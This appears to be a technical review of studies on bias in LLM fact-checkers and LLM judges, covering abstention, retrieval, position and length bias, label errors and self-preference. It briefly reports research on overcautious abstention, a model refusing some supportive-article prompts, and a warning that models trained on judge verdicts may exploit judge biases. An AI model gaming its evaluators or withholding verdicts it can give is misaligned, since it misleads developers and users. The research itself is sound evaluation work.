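Bias can enter at each step, starting when the system decides what counts as a claim. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, left out statements such as "Sabalenka had a great match" because nobody can prove them right or wrong. A claim can also lose its context when it is cut out of a text. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found test items such as "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" was. Their deliberately strict automatic filter discarded about 42% of the collected statements as unverifiable or ambiguous.

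In the second step, a model's beliefs about a claim can influence the search. For example, HerO, an open fact-checking system, has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then retrieves real documents that resemble them. In the third step, the verdict can depend on the order of the passages, the rules that a program applies to the verifier's answer, and the yes/no wording discussed earlier.

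### A verdict that avoids deciding

A verifier with three verdicts has two thresholds instead of one. The first sets how much evidence against a claim is required for the label "refuted", and the second sets how much evidence in favour is required for "supported". Claims that meet neither threshold get the third label. With the thresholds far enough apart, a verifier can avoid nearly all false acceptances and false rejections, but only by giving most claims the third label. Its error rates are therefore informative only alongside the share of claims it labels "supported" or "refuted".

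*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent open models on 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of professional fact-checkers. For each claim, every model received the evidence the dataset's annotators had recorded, mixed with passages about other claims. According to the answer key, the evidence supported 105 claims, refuted 105, was insufficient for 45 and conflicted for 45.

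| Model | "Not enough information" verdicts | Supported claims recognised, of 105 | Refuted claims recognised, of 105 | Other verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 93 | 72 | 74 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 151 | 44 | 73 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 139 | 44 | 76 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 218 | 19 | 38 | 72% |

All four models used the third label at least twice as often as it appears in the answer key. The larger Qwen model recognised almost as many refuted claims as the smaller one but far fewer supported ones, so the main difference is that it needed more evidence to label a claim as supported. Some of this strictness may be reasonable, since evidence has to cover all of a claim to support it but can refute it by contradicting one part.

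The value of the larger model's caution depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is. Leaving aside the third label, the smaller model gave 153 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, and the larger gave 118 right and 28 wrong. If an abstention counts as neutral, the larger model is the better choice only when a wrong verdict does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The researchers switched reasoning off, so these results may not apply to models that think before they answer. But stronger models can be cautious too. In *DeepSciVerify* (2026), GPT-5.4 read scientific claims with the abstracts of the papers they cited, and it answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstracts supported. A Claude model in the same test tended to give definite verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 also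 overused the label for insufficient evidence, while Mistral answered "support" for 179 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 65 for Llama 3.1 and 35 for Qwen3.

If the third label is removed, a verifier has to give the claims it is unsure about one of the other two. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models claims without evidence and allowed only "supports" or "refutes". On FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 66% of the true claims and accepted only 9% of the false ones (c of about −0.9). It seems to have treated unfamiliar claims as false.

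A verifier can mistake missing evidence for refutation even when a third label is available. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, therefore includes a rule, with three worked examples, that evidence never refutes something it doesn't mention. According to the paper, without this rule, gaps in the evidence would count as factual errors and inflate the rate of false claims.

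### Reducing needless abstentions

Combining verifiers can worsen the overuse of "not enough evidence". *An Experimental Study* paired each language model with a smaller model trained to label whether one text follows from another, and answered "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. The language models alone gave this answer for 48% to 64% of the claims and the pairs for 64% to 72%, while it was correct for 50%. In most disagreements the language model had already answered "not enough evidence", so the rule changed only the cases where it had given a definite verdict. On SciFact, a dataset in which every claim is either supported or contradicted, each of those changes produced a wrong answer.

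Repeating the question worked better. Pavlíček and colleagues asked Qwen 3.5 9B for five verdicts on each claim, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196 out of 300.

In a more elaborate procedure, two model roles quote evidence for and against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor model then assesses what each quotation establishes, without being told which side it was meant to help, and the program works out the verdict. Used alone, this procedure abstained on almost half the claims and was right on only 153 to 164. Used as an override that replaced the model's verdict only when the procedure reached a decision, it raised Qwen 3.5 27B from 156 correct verdicts to between 176 and 186, depending on which models filled the roles. The smaller Qwen model did as well or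 better without any help.

### How retrieval changes the verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, compared verdicts with and without retrieval on 500 AVeriTeC claims, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Without retrieval, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims. In a version of HerO that used the same model and retrieved documents, that share fell to 2.4%, and "refuted" verdicts rose from 27% to 67%. About three in five claims in AVeriTeC as a whole are refuted, which is close to the 67%, but label counts don't show whether the individual verdicts were right.

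Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and GLM-4, both models from 2024, write 92 news stories from prompts that contained errors. Some of the stories were impossible, such as the late Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers, and others gave a real event the wrong date or place. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims by hand, and the models judged each one. In the retrieval test, GPT-4o checked the 697 claims from its own stories, using up to five Google results per claim.

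| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, no search | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| True claims, with search | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False claims, no search | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| False claims, with search | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Without a search, GPT-4o did much better on true claims than on false ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because true claims are more likely to appear in a model's training data. Most of the gap came from abstentions, which is understandable, because an event's absence from the training data doesn't prove that it didn't happen. Local news was harder than national news for the same reason. GPT-4o failed to give a correct, well-reasoned verdict on 80% of the local claims and 39% of the national ones.

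Searching removed the advantage that true claims had, partly because rejections of true claims rose from 2% to 15%. Across all claims, abstentions fell from 45% to 16%, and wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. Searching added a net 144 right verdicts and 59 wrong ones, so it helps unless the harm from a wrong verdict is more than 2.4 times the benefit of a right one.

Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts. GPT-4o also gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search found nothing. Of those verdicts, 64 were right, but about three quarters of all the claims were false, so guessing "false" would usually have been right. The prompt introduced the search results but then gave an empty list, and the researchers think the model may have taken this as a sign that the claim was false.

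Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer model, shows a similar weakness. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked the same claims first against small collections of relevant passages and then against full collections, including one of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. The model was 17 to 29 points less accurate with the full collections. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss was on those whose right answer was "not enough information". For many of these, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, while the full one nearly always contains something related, which probably led the model to judge the claim true or false instead.

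Better retrieval would help models check claims. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models that judged biomedical claims scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

### Slanted searches

Bakke and Heggelund also tested whether a biased search leads to biased verdicts. They had Llama 3.1 8B write HerO's imaginary articles under three instructions: support the claim, refute it, or give a balanced view. The rest of the system stayed the same.

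The instructions changed many of the retrieved documents. When the researchers pooled the documents from any two instructions, 44% to 58% came from only one, which they report as "approximately 50%". If the two sets were equally large, 28% to 41% of each set was missing from the other. Compared with HerO's usual prompt, the supportive articles moved 4% of the verdicts from "refuted" to "supported". The other two instructions changed the share of each label by at most 0.8 points.

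Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is robust to changes in the evidence. They base this on the totals for each label and on the system's overall benchmark score, which stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. But verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in both measures. One false claim about an American politician, which they trace through the system, received three different verdicts: "not enough evidence" with the usual prompt, "conflicting evidence" with the supportive one and "refuted" with the other two. The share of individual verdicts that changed could therefore be well above 4%.

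When asked to write an article supporting a claim, the model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with two when asked to refute them. For "5G causes COVID-19", it replied that it couldn't help. The paper describes the refused claims in one place as ones the model believes to be false and in another as potentially harmful, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The effect is probably small in ordinary use, since HerO's usual prompt led to refusals for only five claims. It would matter more in a system that deliberately searches for evidence on both sides, because the supporting side would sometimes be missing.

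### When the evidence is there and the system still abstains

A fact-checking system can abstain even when its model gives a definite verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the search over the small collections found all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and the model had the complete evidence in its prompt for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33, and a program overruled its definite verdicts on the other 18.

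The program applied rules meant to prevent unsupported verdicts. One rule accepted "supported" only if the model had marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and correctly explained that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported". Because the model had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

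The rules lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65%, which is slightly worse than answering "refuted" every time. When ten models from eight families judged a fixed set of passages, they also abstained and had verdicts overruled. A developer who sees too many abstentions should therefore compare the model's own verdicts with the final ones before changing the model or the search.

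### Where the evidence stands in the prompt

Bernardelle and colleagues measured how the position of evidence in a prompt affects a model's accuracy in checking claims. They placed the relevant sentences at 11 positions in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and filled the rest with a Wikipedia article about llamas. They tested five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on claims from the HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER datasets. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end. The table gives the results for FEVEROUS, with the range over the four prompt lengths.

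| Model | Claim only | Evidence without filler | Evidence first | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 79–80% | 55–69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% |

The small models often did worse with evidence in the middle of a long prompt than with no evidence. Half of the FEVEROUS claims are true, so a model could score near 50% by guessing or by giving nearly every claim the same verdict.

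One result on ClimateFEVER suggests a bias. Qwen3 8B was 79% accurate when given only the claim, but 33% accurate when the evidence appeared four fifths of the way through a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. About 70% of the claims in that dataset have the same label, so if every reply contained a verdict, the model must have got more than half of those claims wrong. It got 16% of them wrong when given only the claim.

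Bernardelle and colleagues used filler unrelated to the claims, whereas a real search returns passages that compete with the evidence. Prompts in real searches are also often shorter. When Qwen 3.5 9B read usually eight passages per claim, reordering them changed whether its answer was right on 8% of the claims, based on comparing one reading with the majority of five. Some of this may be random variation, since the same model changed 20 of 293 verdicts in the companion study when it received the same prompts again.

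The language of the material may also matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refuted 80% of false claims in English but only 18% in Romanian. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised this to 51%. The test included no true claims, so it cannot show whether the model was less able to recognise false claims in Romanian or just less willing to answer "refuted".

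### Errors in the answer key

All these measurements depend on correct labels. Seo and colleagues combined items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, in which a verifier decides whether a document supports a statement. Of 1,749 items, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous item, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

Most of the doubtful labels were "not attributable". After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, the number of "not attributable" items fell from 869 to 693, while "attributable" items rose from 872 to 897. Errors like these can make an unbiased verifier look lenient. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of unsupported statements and 10% of supported ones, and a fifth of the statements labelled "not attributable" are actually supported. It will appear to reject only 74% of unsupported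 statements. Its measured d' will be 1.9 instead of 2.6, and its threshold +0.3 instead of zero.

The clean-up also changed the models' rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The models compared date from 2024 and early 2025, but the faulty labels also affect tests of newer models on the same benchmarks.

The clean-up may favour language models. To save work, the researchers inspected only 344 items, chosen because at least one of four models disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three model-based checks. They therefore did not inspect wrong labels that all four models agreed with. The human annotators also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them.

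The ambiguous items show which way a verifier leans when the evidence doesn't settle the question. GPT-4o and o1 called about 85% of them attributable when given only instructions, and about 60% when the prompt also included nine worked examples. The examples also improved nearly all the models' scores on the clear items. Seo and colleagues recommend including worked examples in any comparison of verifiers.

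### A verifier trained to find fault

Training can push a verifier the other way. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match each part of a statement to the source, explain its reasoning and, if it rejected the statement, name the type of error and suggest a fix. They tested it on the cleaned items from *Verifying the Verifiers*.

| | Unsupported statements accepted | Supported statements rejected | d' | c |
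|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 31.8% | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.4% | 35.9% | 1.0 | −0.15 |

Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart, but also more likely to reject claims. It often rejected paraphrases. In one case, the source described a regulation aimed at "lowering greenhouse gas output", and the model rejected the statement that the policy was meant to "reduce emissions" because "emissions" is the broader term.

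Yuan and colleagues attribute the bias toward reporting errors to the part of the reward that scores the error diagnosis. Their formula gives a model 30% of this part for wrongly reporting an error in a supported statement, but nothing for reporting no error in an unsupported one. This favors reporting an error when the model is unsure. However, the incentive is slight because this part makes up only 15% of the main reward, and they haven't yet trained a version without it to see whether the bias disappears.

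## Position and length when a judge compares two texts

Judges often compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers keep the winning answer, and they also use such verdicts as training data, so that a model learns to write more like the winners. If the judge favors long answers, the model will learn to write long ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that a model trained this way may exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

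Position bias and length bias can both distort a judge's comparison of two texts. Similarly, where the evidence appears in a prompt can change a fact-checking verdict.

### Longer summaries win

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of position and length on summaries of 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarised every article. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after them. Each judge gave 2,400 verdicts per layout. The experiment had no human labels, so it measured only how consistent the verdicts were.

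The target length for each summary was a tenth of the article. When the judges compared first drafts, the longer one won 74% of the time. Some of that preference was probably justified, because the summarizers mostly missed the target by writing too little. GLM's typical first draft was only 23% of the target length, so it had to leave out a lot.

Only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. Zarei and colleagues therefore enforced the length with a loop:

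1. A program counts the words and accepts any draft within 10% of the target.
2. If the draft fails, the program tells the summarizer its word count, the target and the difference, and asks for a rewrite. It doesn't suggest what to add or cut.
3. After five failed drafts, the loop starts a new conversation and states a lower limit, while still checking against the true target.
4. After 100 drafts, the program keeps the closest one. This happened for 4 of the 800 summaries.

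With the lengths matched, the longer summary won 57% of the time, down from 74%. The average gap between winner and loser fell from 13–14 words to about one. But a summarizer that lengthens a short draft also adds information, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original preference was bias.

Zhou and colleagues separated length from quality more cleanly. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked, and had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. They kept the 291 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. After the rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 11% of the verdicts it had got right on the original pairs, o4-mini reversed 31% and Qwen3-8B reversed 41%. If length sometimes swayed Gemini too, the filter removed those pairs and these percentages are too low.

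Padding also isolates the effect of length, because it adds words without adding content. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a stock passage to answers and scored how much it biased the judges. The score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

*Reliability without Validity* reached a more optimistic conclusion. For all 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011, compared with 0.25 before length control and 0.16 after in Zarei and colleagues' data. Such a low correlation is surprising, since fuller answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat more often. I would put more weight on the tests that changed the length deliberately.

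### The slot next to the article

Once the lengths matched, position became the larger problem. Zarei and colleagues first required the judges to pick a winner, and swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In the table, slot A holds the summary shown first and slot B the one shown second. Each cell gives the share of pairs on which the same slot won in both orders.

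| Judge | Article first: A | Article first: B | Article last: A | Article last: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

Slot A is next to the article when the article comes first, and slot B is next to it when the article comes last. The judges favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight settings, although GPT-OSS-120b was almost balanced when the article came last. DeepSeek strongly favoured A in one layout and B in the other, so it did not simply prefer the text it read first. Some of the flips were due to chance. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11% to 15% of their verdicts, and the other two judges changed 2% to 4%.

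The effect doesn't hold for every prompt. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, also had judges compare summaries in both orders, using the older SummEval benchmark. Their prompt put the source text first and allowed ties. All three judges favoured slot B, the one further from the source.

| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | A won both times | B won both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
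| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order of the two texts more than six times as often as DeepSeek's. When the same slot won in both orders, it was B in all but one case. GPT-4o-mini's preference for B matches the one exception in Zarei and colleagues' results, where it also favoured B when the article came first.

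Neither model behaves this way on all material. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared chatbot answers and chose one slot about 54% of the time, which is close to neutral. This measure can understate bias, because preferences for A on some pairs and for B on others cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority vote favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore needs to measure position bias with the prompt and the kind of text the judge will be given.

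The test should also move the better text in both directions. Zhou and colleagues moved the better answer from slot A to slot B, which overturned 46% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts and 8% to 10% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But a judge that always chose slot B would pass their test, because its verdict would always be correct after the move.

### Does position fill in for quality?

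Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge chooses by position when it can't see a difference in quality but still has to pick one. If so, the judges should flip mostly on pairs of very similar summaries. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts' meanings are similar. The average similarity was 0.876 for the pairs on which a judge flipped and 0.868 for the others, a negligible difference. A second measure, which compares who does what to whom in the two summaries regardless of wording, gave much the same result.

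They reply that nearly all the pairs were close, so position could have decided any of them. That may be right, but it makes the interpretation hard to test and doesn't explain why a judge flipped on some pairs and not others. The results for individual settings slightly support the interpretation. In the three settings with the most flips (46% to 53% of pairs), the flipped pairs were more similar than the others by 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five settings, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.007.

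Similarity between two texts is also a poor measure of how close they are in quality, since two summaries may be identical except for one wrong number, or share hardly any wording and be equally good. Studies of quality itself support the reading better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

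The judges' use of ties supports the same conclusion. When Zarei and colleagues allowed the answer "equal", pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which they chose a winner both times. This difference is more than three times that between flipped and unflipped pairs.

### Letting the judge answer "equal"

When a judge must pick a winner, its verdicts don't show which pairs it would have called ties. Suppose 100 forced verdicts split evenly between two systems. The judge might have preferred each system 50 times, or it might have had no preference in any pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many a researcher collects.

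Yet adding "equal" as an option in the prompt often made the verdicts less consistent. The judges in Zarei and colleagues' experiment often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. If these cases count as disagreements, total disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. DeepSeek answered "equal" on only one pair in 2,400, but the option's presence strengthened its preference for slot A, and its disagreement rate between the two orders rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first.

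The option worked better together with a step called reflection. The judge first reads each summary alone and writes a short paragraph on each of four criteria: factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then sees both summaries with these notes and decides each criterion separately. The judge uses the same notes for both orders, which gives it a stable basis for comparison.

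The table shows the share of comparisons in which the two orders gave different results. The last column shows how often the same summary won both times under the full procedure.

| Judge and layout | Overall verdict, forced | By criterion, forced | By criterion, with reflection and "equal" | Same winner both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27% | 40% | 18% | 15% |
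| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25% | 33% | 11% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53% | 40% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 46% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 49% | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 24% | 34% | 12% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 33% | 38% | 13% | 29% |

Zarei and colleagues report that the full procedure cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with forced judging by criterion, in which the judge must pick a winner on each criterion. That baseline was less consistent than a simple overall verdict in seven of the eight settings. When a judge has to say which of two fluent summaries is more fluent, it may choose by position. Compared with the overall verdict, which most developers would be replacing, the full procedure cut disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and raised it by 29% in the other.

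Much of the gain came from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same summary both times on only 9% to 29%. So many ties may be right for fluency, where competent models differ little. On informativeness, the judges picked winners more often, but their answers also changed much more often with the order, at a median rate of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency.

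GPT-4o-mini was still badly biased by position when it chose a winner. When it picked a winner in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 42% to 51% of comparisons, compared with 7% to 21% for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120b.

A high rate of ties is a bigger problem in verification, because when one solution is correct and the other is wrong, "equal" is a wrong answer even if the judge gives it in both orders. A developer can still send tied pairs to a person or a stronger judge.

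### Stable verdicts can be wrong

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with an answer key. Swapping the order of the two texts changed the winner on 31% to 50% of the pairs. On the other pairs, the judges chose the right answer only 60% to 69% of the time. A developer who kept only the consistent verdicts would therefore discard up to half of the pairs and still get about a third of the rest wrong.

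On the flipped pairs, where the judge picked a different answer in each order, accuracy in the original order was 47% to 51%. Accuracy across both orders had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two verdicts on each pair was right.

The same arithmetic limits the accuracy of a judge that flips. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The flip rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of the MiniMax M2 series. A judge that flips on 14.7% of pairs must get at least 7% of its verdicts wrong across the two orders. This partly explains the strong negative correlation (−0.957) between accuracy and flip rate across the eight judges.

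Using a newer judge doesn't reliably reduce bias. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the four releases, had the 14.7% rate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Opus 4.6 split its choices almost evenly between the two positions, while GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58% of the time.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias either. In that study, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost the same verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, but favoured one slot 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Yang and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over one judge's repeated verdicts added little, because those verdicts tended to share the same errors.

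Judges can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Zarei and colleagues combined each judge's verdicts from both orders and compared the results between judges. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.29 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the judges ranked the four summarizers in a similar order. Their experiment can't show which judge was right about a given pair.

### What swapping and averaging removes

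When results are averaged over both orders, each text comes first half the time, so neither gains from its position. But averaging also makes real differences look smaller.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model this with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks a given text. Let s be the judge's preference for text X over text Y when position plays no part, and let b be the pull of the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks X are then:

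X shown first: s + b

X shown second: s − b

Suppose s is 1 and b is 2. Without position bias, the judge would pick X 73% of the time. With the bias, the judge picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 27% when X comes second. The average is 61%, so X still wins, but by less than it should. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which equals s.

A judge usually outputs only a letter, so researchers have to estimate s and b from many comparisons. Judging a pair in only one order can't separate the two, because a high s + b could come from a better text or a strong position bias. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and use swapped pairs to separate them. Cai and colleagues show that overlapping comparisons can also do this without swapping every pair, if the orders vary suitably.

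Both methods assume that a judge's preference for a position is the same for every pair. This assumption is doubtful across different prompts, since moving the article reversed DeepSeek's preference.

Swapping the two texts doubles the number of verdicts. To avoid some of the extra verdicts, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict, whether that verdict would flip. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the classifier picked out the one that flipped 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They haven't tested how many second verdicts this would save, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

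A developer can avoid position bias by scoring each text alone, but this doesn't remove length bias. Many reward models, which are judges trained to give a text a numerical score, work this way. In Zhou and colleagues' rewriting test, length overturned between 12.5% and 38.2% of the correct verdicts of seven reward models. Two of them were each about 83% accurate on the original pairs across all the tests, yet length overturned 15.5% of one's correct verdicts and 38.2% of the other's.

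Swapping the order of the two texts doesn't remove length bias. Training may help with both position and length bias. The survey of reward modelling describes a method that rewards a judge for correct verdicts that stay the same in both orders. Zhou and colleagues reduced several biases by training judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the feature that misleads judges.

Even a judge with no position bias may favour different qualities in an answer than people do. Cai and colleagues therefore combined more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges with a limited number of human comparisons. After estimating and removing each judge's position bias, they used the human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared preferences. On Chatbot Arena, this produced a ranking of 20 models close to the ranking from held-out human votes. It did so even with fewer than 800 human comparisons, which were not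 always enough to produce a usable ranking on their own.

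## Do models favour their own text, or text they believe is theirs?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It is harder to detect than position bias, because a judge that usually picks its own answer may be biased or may write better answers than the others.

When researchers control for text quality, most of the reported self-preference disappears, although some larger models still favour their own wrong answers. Labels saying who wrote a text have a separate effect. In several experiments, they changed the judge model's verdict even when they were false.

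### Recognition and familiarity

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. The models summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written.

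Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This was also true when the test articles came from the collection that the model had not been fine-tuned on. Scores for other copies, fine-tuned on unrelated tasks such as picking the summary with more vowels, lay on the same line.

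However, the fine-tuning also moved many of the models' answers from near 50% to near 0% or 100%. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own text on both questions, this shift would raise both scores even if recognition had no influence on preference. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence, but not proof, of a causal link.

They also did not control for quality. For every pair of models, the two judges' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some articles each judge preferred its own. At least one judge must have been wrong on those articles, but this doesn't show which judge was biased or by how much.

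Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. They suggest that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it, and that a judge's own text is especially familiar to it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. As a model reads, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the N tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

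perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model assigned every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with the human votes in Chatbot Arena. Of the six open models in the main perplexity test, four favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have no additional effect.

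But a preference for familiar text doesn't always produce self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own answers. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study, but the researchers couldn't test their explanation on it because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

### Is the preference justified?

GPT-4's result also shows that bias is hard to separate from quality. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score.

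However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. A judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have matched the human votes 87.6% of the time, and GPT-4 as judge matched them 88.0% of the time. The pairs that GPT-4 lost probably include many close calls, on which any judge would agree less with the votes. In one pair that GPT-4 lost, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred the plain list and GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which looks more like a difference in taste than an error.

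Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks because their answers can be checked. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. Judges that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. They were also better at picking the right answer when only one of the two was right.

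The researchers call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful in the reverse case. On the mathematics problems where exactly one answer was right, 96.6% of the self-preferences of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, were legitimate. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on these problems and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

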